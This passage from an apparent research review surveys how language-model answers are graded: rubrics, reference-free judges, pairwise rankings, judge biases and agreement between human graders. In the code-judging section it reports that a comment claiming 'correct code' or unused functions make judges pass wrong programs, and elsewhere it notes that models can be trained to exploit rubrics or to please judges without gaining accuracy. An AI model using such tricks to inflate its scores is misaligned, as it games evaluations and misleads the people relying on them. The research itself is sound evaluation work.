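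A length penalty can also encourage developers to aim for a particular length. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system whose answers scored worst when they were shorter than 2,000 characters, because they left out required points. Above 5,000 characters, the penalty lowered the score by more than the extra content raised it. The developers told the system how long its answers should be, and the average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters.

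Defenders of rubrics can reply that longer answers often deserve more points because they cover more. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six versions of two models answer 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams. Within each question, longer answers tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of at least 0.60, yet one model's answers were 2.3 times as long as the other's and scored almost the same overall (0.875 compared with 0.868). Lin concludes that the grader rewarded completeness, not length. But the answers averaged only a few hundred characters, so the result may not apply to long medical advice or explanations of code.

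Training a model to meet rubrics doesn't necessarily make its answers longer. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that a medical model's average answer fell from 683 tokens to 364 after such training, but cautions that short answers can still exploit a rubric's weaknesses.

### How to word and score a requirement

Most of these benchmarks score each requirement as met or unmet. Sharma and colleagues compared this with a three-level scale that adds "partially met", and found that language models agreed with human graders about 20 percentage points more often on the two-level scale. Part of the difference arises because a third option gives graders another way to disagree. Still, with two-level scoring, an answer can earn partial credit by meeting some of the requirements, and graders do not have to decide what counts as partially meeting one.

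The wording of a rubric can affect scores even when its meaning stays the same. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini reordered and paraphrased rubrics, and found that scores shifted more with methods that relied directly on the rubric's text. Converting the rubric into a fixed scoring specification and adjusting the scores afterwards made them more stable. Scores from simple, concise rubrics shifted less even without these changes.

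A grader may also hardly respond when the meaning of a requirement changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of HealthBench requirements and had a language model grade the same answers again. The verdict flipped for only 16.8% of one set of answers and 32.2% of another. The study counts every unchanged verdict as a failure, which may be too harsh, because an answer that never mentions a drug should fail both a requirement to recommend it and a requirement to advise against it. Mistral-7B, the small model that wrote the reversed requirements, may also have gotten some of them wrong.

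Clearer wording probably won't make doctors agree. Borgohain and Mariathas found more disagreement about HealthBench requirements that called for value judgements, but the features they tested, including wording and length, explained only about 1% of the variation. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the scenario itself lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, but even this explained only about 3% of the variation.

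### Rubrics written by models

Good rubrics take a long time to write. ResearchRubrics took more than 2,800 hours of human work for 101 questions, or about 28 hours each, including the time spent writing the questions. To save time, many benchmark developers have a language model draft the rubric and a person review it. Sharma and colleagues object that the draft may anchor the reviewer, who corrects it without noticing what it leaves out. They also worry that grading becomes circular when language models both write the rubric and apply it.

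The risk is probably smaller when the model extracts requirements from something people have already written. Kim and colleagues' model worked from discussions in which users had explained what they needed, and its main weakness was leaving requirements out. Lin had GPT-5.6 Sol extract rubrics from published exam materials, most of which included an official answer. Cheaper models then applied these rubrics as reliably as the most expensive ones. This shows that the models agreed with each other, but no human graded the exam answers, so it doesn't show whether an examiner would have agreed with them.

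Lin also regraded answers to 12 of the questions to test which part of the rubric mattered. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping any official answer left the graders' intraclass correlation almost unchanged, at 0.888 compared with 0.880. For exam questions like these, a list of requirements added little to a good reference answer. When Lin removed the official answers too, the correlation fell to 0.628 and scores rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The graders could still tell good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question they could solve, but did much worse on questions whose answers they needed to look up.

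## Grading by judgement without a reference answer

Someone has to prepare tests, keywords, reference answers or rubrics for each question, whereas a reference-free judge needs only the question and the answer. Supporters of this method hold that a capable model, or the person who asked, can recognise a good answer even if they couldn't have written it. For example, a developer can apply a suggested fix for a crash and see whether the program runs. Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, relies on people's choices between pairs of answers.

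The usual argument for grading without a reference answer is that checking an answer is easier than finding one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that producing an answer means searching a vast space of possibilities, whereas evaluating one does not. A developer may need an afternoon to find the line that causes a crash, but may need only a minute to confirm that a suggested line is the cause. A judge may also accept answers that a list would have missed. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) finds that language models leave out valid answers when they list acceptable ones, and compares this to the gap between recall and recognition. However, according to *The Future of Facts* (2026), models are better at verifying facts than producing them only within a certain range of exposure to those facts in training.

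### Single scores and pairwise comparisons

A judge can score each answer alone, for example from 1 to 5, or pick the better of two. If the judge has to pick one, the result can't show that both answers are bad.

Comparing answers makes small differences easier to detect. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,352 pairs of answers to programming tasks, each with one correct and one wrong answer. When the model QwQ-32B scored programs separately from 1 to 5, it gave the correct program the higher score in 46% of pairs, the wrong one the higher score in 7%, and both the same score in 47%. Breaking the ties at random would have given an accuracy of 69%, below the roughly 77% it reached by comparing the programs directly.

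Researchers usually turn such choices into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model i a strength θ_i. The probability that its answer beats one from model j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ_j − θ_i))

Suppose models A, B and C have strengths of 1.2, 0.4 and 0. A then beats B with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 0.69, and beats C with probability 0.77. Researchers estimate the strengths by finding the values that make the observed wins and losses most likely. If the only data are that A beat B in 69 of 100 comparisons, the best estimate of the gap between them is ln(69/31), or 0.80. Because all the strengths lie on one scale, the formula can also predict how A would do against C from their results against B.

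Only the gaps between strengths affect the probabilities. Adding 5 to every strength wouldn't change them, so you can't tell from the ratings whether the best model answers 90% of questions correctly or 9%.

### Pairwise rankings compared with accuracy

*Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) tested whether the models that win pairwise comparisons are also the most accurate. The researchers used five benchmarks with known answers, removed the options from the multiple-choice questions, and collected answers from 10 to 27 models on each. A judge compared pairs of answers without seeing the reference answer and chose the one it was more confident was right. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking to these choices and compared it with the ranking by accuracy. They also had the same judge mark each answer individually as correct or incorrect.

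These are the rank correlations with accuracy (Kendall's tau) when the judge was gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI:

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Pairwise comparisons | Single verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 10 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| GSM8K | 27 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 13 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| SimpleQA | 11 | 0.56 | 0.24 |

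Spearman's rho between the pairwise and accuracy rankings was above 0.9 on every benchmark except SimpleQA. On MMLU-Pro, the two rankings disagreed about only 4 of the 66 pairs of models. Remeli and Hardt had left out models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's, which makes ranking easier, but including those models for GSM8K lowered tau only from 0.85 to 0.82.

Single verdicts did slightly better than comparisons on four of the five benchmarks. Comparisons had a clear advantage only on SimpleQA, where gpt-oss-20b could answer just 4.9% of the questions itself. Remeli and Hardt tried four other judges on that benchmark:

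| Judge | Judge's own accuracy on SimpleQA | Tau, pairwise comparisons | Tau, single verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.3% | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| gemma-3-27b | 9.6% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| phi-4 | 4.5% | 0.16 | −0.48 |

A judge that answers only one question in twenty correctly can still put nearly four-fifths of the model pairs in the right order. Three of the four weak judges also ranked models better by comparing answers than by judging each one alone. But with phi-4 or gemma-3-27b as the judge, the pairwise ranking was not much better than a random order. Some weak judges are therefore good enough to rank models, but a researcher who doesn't know the correct answers may not be able to tell which ones.

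Every question in the study had a definite answer, and Remeli and Hardt say it remains unknown whether pairwise rankings reflect correctness on open-ended tasks. Their judges were all language models, so the study also doesn't show that human users' votes reflect accuracy.

### Pairs that are both right or both wrong

In about 58% of Remeli and Hardt's comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to choose on some other basis. A simple example shows why this need not spoil the ranking. Suppose model X answers 70% of questions correctly, model Y answers 50% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Only X is right on 35% of the questions and only Y on 15%. On the remaining half, both are right or both are wrong. If the judge picks the right answer four times in five when there is only one, and otherwise tosses a coin, X wins

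0.35 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.50 × 0.5 = 0.56

of the comparisons. The coin tosses bring the two models closer together but leave X ahead. To put Y ahead, the judge would have to favour Y's answers in more than 62% of the pairs where correctness can't decide the matter.

In the real data, even these pairs contained useful information. A ranking based on them alone had an average tau of 0.68, compared with 0.80 for all pairs. More accurate models tended to write cleaner answers, and the judges preferred those. Remeli and Hardt traced part of this to "echo", in which a model continues after its final answer, repeating itself or inventing new questions. They added echo to answers that had none and showed the pairs to o3. It chose the first answer 65% of the time without echo, 29% when the first answer had echo, and 81% when the second did. When only one answer in a pair was correct, echo had no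 clear effect.

This help may not last. Echo appeared in none of GPT-4o's answers and in 98% of those from the small Qwen3-0.6B, so it is a useful clue only when some of the models have this fault. A developer could also train a model to write the kind of answer that judges prefer without making it more accurate. Remeli and Hardt didn't test whether the rankings would still hold if that happened.

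### Whether a judge needs the answer

Shah and colleagues measured how much a reference answer helps a judge. Human experts scored answers to 136 Stack Overflow questions, using the accepted answers as a guide. Six language models then judged whether each answer was acceptable, with or without the accepted answer and with or without an instruction to reason step by step. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that agreed with the experts:

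| Judge | Unaided | Reasoning only | Reference only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78.3 | 73.9 | 83.6 | 84.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.3 | 81.7 | 82.1 | 82.8 |
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 80.7 | 77.6 | 81.9 | 81.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.7 | 76.1 | 80.3 | 81.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 79.9 | 80.1 | 81.1 | 80.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.3 | 66.6 | 72.9 | 74.9 |

The reference alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy by 5.3 points but no other model's by more than 1.6. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gain of 0.8 points is about one more correct verdict. Reasoning without a reference made four of the six models less accurate. The small gains may understate the value of a reference, because the questions were from 2018 to 2023 and the judges could have seen the accepted answers in training. But the experts had also used those answers, which may have favoured judges that were given them.

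Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, found a much larger effect by separating the questions that a judge could answer from those it couldn't. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning from an older benchmark, MT-Bench. Experts marked 1,200 answers from six models, and five of those models then acted as judges. GPT-4o's agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was:

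| Task | Could GPT-4o answer the question? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two answers | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Comparing two answers | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Scoring one answer | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Scoring one answer | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

When GPT-4o had no reference and couldn't answer the question itself, its verdicts on single answers were only slightly better than chance. The figures for comparisons are higher partly because every pair contained one right and one wrong answer, which a benchmark can't arrange. With an expert's reference, even the small Qwen 2.5 7B judged single answers better than GPT-4o did without one. Chandak and colleagues' tiny matcher had a similar advantage over a much larger judge.

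An expert has to check the reference answer but doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' kappa was 0.46 without a reference, 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that experts had verified, and 0.69 with an answer that an expert had written.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, offer an explanation for this pattern. They assume that a judge without a reference solves the question itself and passes an answer only if it matches its own. Let c be the probability that the judge finds the right answer, and k the number of possible answers. The judge then passes a right answer with probability c. It passes a wrong one with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1), the chance that it made the same mistake. The probability that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, with ties counting as half, is

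AUC = 1/2 + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1))

A value of 0.5 means the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones. For free text, k is very large, so the formula approaches (1 + c)/2, and a judge that can answer 60% of the questions (c = 0.6) would score 0.80. Chen and colleagues treat the formula as an upper limit, because a real judge's scores contain random noise and the judge may make the same mistakes as the model it grades.

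Chen and colleagues tested this with a Claude Sonnet model. On research mathematics questions with five options, it solved 27%, where guessing would solve 20%. The formula limits the AUC to 0.54, and the measured value was 0.49. On factual questions it solved 57%, and the measured AUC was 0.74 against a limit of 0.78. One of the five tests exceeded the limit, with a Claude Haiku model reaching 0.79 on GPQA-Diamond against a limit of 0.69. They suggest that this test either inflated the AUC or underestimated how well Haiku could solve a question when shown a candidate answer.

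The formula applies to questions with one right answer and no shortcut for checking it. When there is a shortcut, such as checking the units or trying an extreme case, a judge can reject an answer without solving the problem. The argument that checking an answer is easier than finding one is strongest for questions with such shortcuts.

A judge can also seem better at recognising right answers than it is, if it is partly recognising easy questions. The Sonnet model's AUC on factual questions was 0.86 across all answers, but 0.74 when the researchers compared right and wrong answers to the same question. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports a related problem in software, where a model that checked patches was more lenient on easy issues.

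Judges have improved as models have become better at solving problems. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, the newest from spring 2026, on JudgeBench. In each of its 350 items, the judge chooses between two answers labelled for objective correctness. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the labels 96.4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 95.6%, compared with 81.2% for GPT-5.4 and 66.7% for GPT-4o. The benchmark may have become too easy, however. Jiang and colleagues point out that earlier benchmarks often took their answers from weaker models such as GPT-4o, whose errors are easier to spot than those of newer models.

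### Preferences for position, length and a model's own answers

Some judges favour whichever answer comes first or second. Norman and colleagues showed judges each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far one position's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Running a judge again doesn't reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts each time because it kept favouring the same position. The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders, as InfiBench did with GPT-4o, although this doubles the number of judgements.

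The evidence on whether judges favour longer answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, though they warn that they used only one prompt. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text, and found that some strongly preferred a longer version of an answer with the same meaning. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. When the longer answer was more complete, all five judges chose it at least 88% of the time. Judges may therefore choose a longer answer because it is more complete, so experiments that change length without changing meaning are a better test of bias.

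Judges may also favour their own answers. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) puts this effect at 10–25%, but the figure comes from a summary of known biases, not a new measurement. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges passed more wrong answers when the answers were their own. Shah and colleagues found little sign of such a preference on coding questions. They compared the score each of six models gave its own answers with the average score the other models gave the same answers. No model scored its own answers significantly higher when given a reference. Two did when there was no reference, but the differences were only marginally significant (p = 0.048 and 0.039), and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for running six tests.

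Shared mistakes could explain much of this. A model that has learned a false claim will state it in an answer and then mark it correct as a judge, even if it doesn't favour its own answers. This would also explain why a human reference reduced the gap in Krumdick and colleagues' study. A different judge model may not solve the problem if both models learned the same mistake in training.

Judges' preferences about style and model family had little effect on Remeli and Hardt's rankings. When Remeli and Hardt added terms to the Bradley-Terry formula for answer length, headings, bold text, lists, and whether the judge and the answering model came from the same family, the rank correlations with accuracy improved only slightly.

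### Judging code without running it

Code is hard to judge without a reference answer, because one wrong character can break a program that otherwise looks fine. Jiang and colleagues had 26 models pick the correct answer from pairs of programs, repairs and unit tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an average accuracy of 82%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Changing the order of the two answers shifted some models' accuracy by up to 14 percentage points.

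Accuracy also depended on which model had written the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right program 90% of the time when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written the pair, but only 73% of the time when it had written the pair itself. Jiang and colleagues suspect that judges respond to coding style as well as correctness. The pairs may also have differed in difficulty. A problem entered the benchmark only if the model had written both a right and a wrong solution to it, so the pairs from a model that was better at coding would come from harder problems and contain subtler mistakes.

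Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested the influence of style directly. They took 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one right and one wrong human solution to each. They then made changes that had no effect on what the programs did. For GPT-4o as the judge of Python code, the pass rates were:

| Change to the code | Right programs passed | Wrong programs passed |
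|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% |
| Comment that reads "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% |
| Random letters as variable names | 87.3% | 44.6% |
| One function that the program never uses | 77.7% | 32.8% |
| Comment that implies the author is a beginner | 79.6% | 29.0% |
| Comments that describe a different task | 60.5% | 17.5% |

GPT-4o passed more than a third of the wrong programs when they were unchanged, and almost half when a two-word comment was added. Comments about a different task caused the largest drop in the share of correct programs passed, 26.7 percentage points in Java. Another judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, passed steadily more wrong programs as more unused functions were added. With eight, it passed 53% of wrong Python programs, up from 37%.

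Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before giving a verdict made it less sensitive to most of the changes, but it then accepted only 64% of the unaltered correct programs, down from 80%. Removing all comments isn't ideal either, because Jiang and colleagues found judges slightly less accurate without them (69.3% compared with 70.3%). Moon and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

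This kind of bias distorts a ranking more than random error does. If one model's answers usually include a claim that the code is correct and another's don't, the judge's mistakes will favour the same model each time, and adding more questions won't cancel them out.

### Ranking models and certifying single answers

A judge can rank models fairly well even when its verdicts on single answers are nearly useless. In Remeli and Hardt's study, gemma-3-27b passed 91% of the answers that models attempted on SimpleQA. It passed about 98% of those from the three most accurate models, although no more than 54% of their answers were right. But it failed between 8% and 22% of the answers from the three least accurate models, and this difference was enough for its ranking of the models to reach a tau of 0.67.

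The evidence therefore supports using judges without reference answers mainly to rank models, and only on questions with definite answers, where researchers have been able to check the ranking. The evidence is much weaker for models that are close in ability or were trained to get high scores from the judge. Relying on a judge to decide whether a single answer is correct is reasonable if the judge can solve that kind of question itself, which researchers have to establish using questions with known answers.

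*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes that, on factual questions, the judge should give a verdict from memory only if it is confident. Otherwise it should look for evidence, and if it is still unsure, pass the answer to a person. This could make the remaining verdicts more trustworthy if the judge's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. But the judge would tend to abstain on the questions it finds hardest, so a benchmark that counted only the judge's verdicts would mostly test models on easier ones.

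## How far expert graders agree with one another and with automatic graders

Benchmark designers usually defend an automatic grader by showing that it agrees with people, but people don't always agree with each other. RubberDuckBench's three graders gave nearly identical scores, but the two software engineers who graded answers for CodeAssistBench gave the same verdict only about three-quarters of the time. Open-source maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had already merged. Whether expert judgments are a usable standard depends partly on why the experts disagree.

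### Slips and reasonable differences

Some disagreements between graders are slips that a second look would fix. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) examines two university computer science exams in which two people independently graded every student's work. On one exam, nine of the 1,038 students got a zero from one grader and real marks from the other. These gaps look like recording mistakes or submissions that one grader never opened.

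Other disagreements remain however carefully experts grade. If a function can raise three kinds of error and an answer names two, one expert may pass the answer because it is useful and another may fail it because it is incomplete. A single expert may even think either verdict would be fair. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It arises when the grading criteria have several valid interpretations, so more than one verdict on the same answer is reasonable.

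Most studies ask each expert for a single verdict, which adds another source of variation. An expert who would accept either a pass or a fail has to pick one, perhaps out of habit. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), combines reasonable differences, slips and forced choices in one formula:

O = F E θ

Here θ gives the shares of experts who, after careful thought, would accept only a pass, only a fail, or either. E is a table of the probabilities of slips, and F is a table of the probabilities that an expert records a pass or a fail when both seem reasonable. O gives the share of experts who record a pass and the share who record a fail.

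Suppose that nobody slips, and that 40% of experts would accept only a pass for some answer, 20% only a fail, and 40% either. If the experts who would accept either choose "fail" three times out of four, the share who record a pass is

0.40 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.50

Experts' labels can split evenly between pass and fail even when 80% of the experts consider a pass reasonable, because some of them would accept either grade. The labels would look the same if half the experts insisted on a pass and half on a fail. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even when experts make no labelling mistakes, asking each for a single label shows what they think only if there is an option for every combination of grades they might find reasonable. A pass-or-fail question therefore needs an added option such as "either".

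### How single labels can favour the wrong judge

A researcher who wants to choose between two automatic judges will normally pick the one that matches the experts' labels more often. Here is an invented example with 100 answers, in which the experts fail every borderline answer when they have to choose:

| Answers | Experts' label | Judge A passes | Judge B passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 clearly correct | Pass | 45 | 50 |
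| 20 clearly wrong | Fail | 10 | 0 |
| 30 borderline (either verdict is reasonable) | Fail | 0 | 30 |
| Agreement with the labels | | 85% | 70% |
| Verdicts that the experts consider reasonable | | 85% | 100% |

Judge A agreed with the experts more often than judge B did, and its pass rate of 55% was much closer to the experts' 50% than judge B's 80% was. But judge A made 15 clear mistakes, while judge B made none, because it differed from the experts only on answers they would have been willing to pass.

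If a benchmark's author wants incomplete answers to fail, judge A grades the borderline answers correctly. But the author should then state that rule in the grading instructions, so that judge B can follow it too.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters with 9 commercial models as judges on 11 real rating tasks. They compared the usual way of choosing judges with one in which raters select every verdict they consider reasonable. In the worst case, judges chosen the usual way performed 31% worse than judges chosen with the fuller ratings. Their examples of ratings with more than one reasonable verdict include helpfulness and toxicity, where standards probably vary more than they do for whether a program works.

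In simulations for the earlier version of the paper, collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than anything else Guerdan and colleagues varied. When raters were offered the full set of options, one rating worked as well as three forced choices. Mistakes by the human raters mattered less, because they tend to lower every judge's agreement and so often leave the judges' ranking unchanged.

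### Two graders on the same exam

Habibullah and colleagues found that human graders can score the same exam differently even with a detailed marking scheme. On a practical exam in computer vision, 570 students wrote code for three questions worth 35 points in total. Twenty graders worked in fixed pairs, and the two graders' totals for a student differed by an average of 2.61 points, or about 7% of the maximum. Across pairs, the average gap ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 points. On a machine learning exam from another course, with about 65 points available, the average gap was 5.13 points.

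The researchers then had language models grade the same work from the question, the marking scheme and a reference solution. On the vision exam, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, differed from the average of the two human grades by only 1.64 points. That isn't directly comparable with the 2.61 points between the two people, because averaging two grades cancels some of each grader's error. If graders' errors are independent, equally large and roughly bell-shaped, a third human of the same quality would differ from the average by

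2.61 × √0.75 ≈ 2.26

A model with an error of 2.4 points would therefore look better than a human grader but actually be slightly worse.

Habibullah and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the model as a third grader. If the humans' grades for a student are G₁ and G₂ and the model's grade is M, they calculate

d = ½(|M − G₁| + |M − G₂|) − |G₁ − G₂|

and average it over all students. Suppose the humans give 24 and 30 points and the model gives 29. The model is an average of 3 points from the humans, who are 6 points apart, so d is −3. A negative average means that adding the model to the pool of graders would introduce less disagreement than adding another person. These are results for three models on the vision exam, with their errors under a "strict grader" instruction in the last column:

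| Model | Error against the graders' average | Average d | Error with the strict instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.86 | −0.37 | 2.75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 | +0.19 | 4.43 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.54 | +1.13 | 5.17 |

GPT-5.5's error of 2.43 was smaller than the gap between the two human graders, but its result was not significantly different from a human grader's. By this test, Gemini 3.1 Pro was significantly better than a human grader and Claude Opus 5 was significantly worse. Habibullah and colleagues point out that "better" here means more reliable, not more correct. If both humans overlook the same bug, a model that catches it will score worse than one that also overlooks it.

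### One instruction that stopped models from grading

The normal prompt described the model as a "strict but fair" teaching assistant. The strict prompt described it as harsh and included instructions to give "the MINIMUM defensible score" for incomplete or faulty work and "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." An instructor might easily write a similar prompt.

The table shows that this made commercial models less accurate but still usable. Models with downloadable weights did much worse. Of the 17 tested, 14 had errors of at least 8 points out of 35, and three of those gave almost every student zero. Larger models did not reliably avoid these errors. The harsh tone contributed little to the errors, since Mistral Small still failed to grade when the researchers replaced "harsh" with "fair" and kept the two sentences about withholding credit.

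One explanation is that the instruction conflicts with a marking scheme that awards partial credit. In two runs that the researchers checked by hand, the written explanations listed partial credit for 20% and 43% of the submissions that received a zero. But other models gave everyone lower marks, and removing the breakdown of points from the prompt made the grading worse, so this conflict can't explain all the failures.

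On the machine learning exam, the same instruction improved 7 of the 17 models. Most of the models had been giving scores that were too high on that exam, and the stricter grading happened to correct some of the excess. An agreement figure therefore applies only to one model with one prompt on one exam, and it has to be checked again if any of these changes.

Habibullah and colleagues largely removed the problem by training five small models on about 3,900 grades from the two exams. All five then graded at least as well as a human grader, and the strict instruction barely affected them. The models' errors were larger for students whose human graders had disagreed. The researchers attribute this to ambiguity in the marking scheme, but part of the pattern would appear anyway, because the average of two conflicting grades is a less reliable target.

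Automatic graders can disagree with experts even when they have a good marking scheme. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o graded language models' answers to a Polish legal exam. Although it had the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis, it scored every answer higher than the examining committee did and barely distinguished the best answers from a much weaker one. It roughly matched the committee on style and language but mostly overlooked the legal and logical weaknesses the committee found. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

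### What developers and models look for in code

Developers choosing between two pieces of code usually have no written criteria, unlike exam graders, who share a marking scheme. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, collected about 500 such choices in each of three settings: code suggested while the developer types, edits that follow an instruction, and answers in a chat. They had 13 models predict which option each developer had preferred.

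The table compares the best model's accuracy with how often a majority of human annotators agreed with the developer. Guessing would score 50%. The models' figures leave out pairs on which a model changed its answer when the options were reordered.

| Setting | Best model | Majority of annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Code suggestions | 68.1% | 83.3% |
| Edits | 56.1% | 66.7% |
| Chat | 67.4% | 70.0% |

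People predicted developers' choices better than models did, but the human figures come from only 30 examples per setting. For edits, the annotators' majority vote matched the developer's choice on 20 of 30 examples (95% confidence interval about 49% to 81%), so the true rate could be as low as chance or well above any model's. The majority vote also helped the annotators by removing some individual mistakes. The models' scores are inflated too, because they leave out inconsistent verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4 was right on 68.1% of the code suggestions where its verdicts were consistent, but on only 55.6% of the full set.

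To find out why the models disagreed with developers, Mittal and colleagues listed features on which two options might differ, such as clarity or error handling. A language model recorded which option had more of each feature. The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate how strongly each feature influenced the choices of the developers and of each judge. Having more of a feature with coefficient β multiplies an option's odds of being chosen by e^β. If clarity had a coefficient of 0.7 for developers and 0.1 for a judge, being clearer would double an option's odds with developers but raise them by only about 11% with the judge.

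Judges and developers gave significantly different weight to eight features. For code suggestions, judges put more weight than developers did on whether the code did the right thing, and less on whether it was clear and explicit. They also undervalued clarity in edits. In chats, they gave more weight than developers did to longer explanations and too little to details specific to the developer's problem.

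In one example, the task was to write a function that counts, for each day, how many days in a row a stock's price had been no higher than it was that day. One version handled every day in a single loop, and the other set the first day's value explicitly before the loop. The developer chose the explicit version, but five of the eight judges with consistent verdicts chose the single loop. Mittal and colleagues describe the disagreement as being about clarity and minimalism.

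Results like these are weak evidence that the judges were wrong about correctness. A developer may prefer the second-best program because it fits the team's conventions, which the judge can't see. The judges' greater emphasis on what the code does may even be an advantage for a benchmark that claims to measure correctness. The study gives good reason not to use developers' preferences as a correctness standard, or a judge's verdict as a measure of those preferences.

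### Ties, chance and repeated verdicts

Experts may also decide that neither of two answers is better, and how a study counts these ties can change a judge's apparent agreement. Norman and colleagues compared their 21 judges with human experts on 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. The judges agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.38 to 0.51. On a 100-point scale, each judge's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points below its raw agreement.

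Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for the gap between raw agreement and kappa, is unlikely to explain all of it. If the three verdicts (first better, second better, tie) were equally common, two graders would agree by chance a third of the time. Raw agreement of 85% would then correspond to a kappa of about 0.78, not the 0.48 that Norman and colleagues give as typical.

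Ties could explain much of the rest. The raw figures leave out pairs that the experts called ties, whereas kappa apparently includes them. Suppose the experts called a fifth of the pairs ties, split the others evenly between the two positions, and faced a judge that never called a tie. Agreement of 85% on the other pairs would be 68% overall. Chance agreement would be 40%, so kappa would be

(0.68 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.47

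which is close to the reported value. If so, the low kappas mainly show that the judges picked a winner where the experts saw none.

The experts' preferences may also be too inconsistent to reveal improvements in the judges. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 agreed with the experts about equally well (kappas of 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457). On JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness, agreement with the labels rose with each newer model (0.309, 0.487 and 0.606).

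A judge's agreement with itself is an even weaker test, since a judge that keeps favouring the same position will repeat its verdicts. When Norman and colleagues ran 16 of the judges several times on the same pairs, the strongly biased Qwen 3 8B had a repeatability score of 0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988, although one position's share of wins was 12.5 percentage points from an even split.

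The median judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of the harder JudgeBench pairs when the two answers were shown in the opposite order. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone validating a judge report kappa, show each pair in both orders, repeat the test at least three times, and use at least two benchmarks, since the ranking of the judges differs between benchmarks.

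### The choice of rating scale

Graders who give scores instead of choosing a winner can disagree because they use the scale differently. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models rate the same 150 items from six benchmarks on three scales. All graders could give fractional scores, so a grader who would give 7 out of 10 could also give the equivalent 3.5 out of 5.

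These are the intraclass correlations between the average human score and the average model score. Unlike ordinary correlation, intraclass correlation falls if one group consistently scores higher than the other.

| Scale | All items | MT-Bench items only |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.517 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.570 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.470 |

Models and people agreed most on the 0–5 scale overall, though only slightly more than on the 0–100 scale. They agreed least on the 0–10 scale overall, but most on that scale for MT-Bench. With only 25 items from each benchmark, the results are too limited to support a universal rule, so a benchmark designer should test a scale before relying on it. Scores from different scales also aren't interchangeable. Even after Li and colleagues converted every score to a range of 0 to 1, Mistral 7B's ratings of the same MT-Bench answers on the three scales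 had an intraclass correlation of only 0.479.

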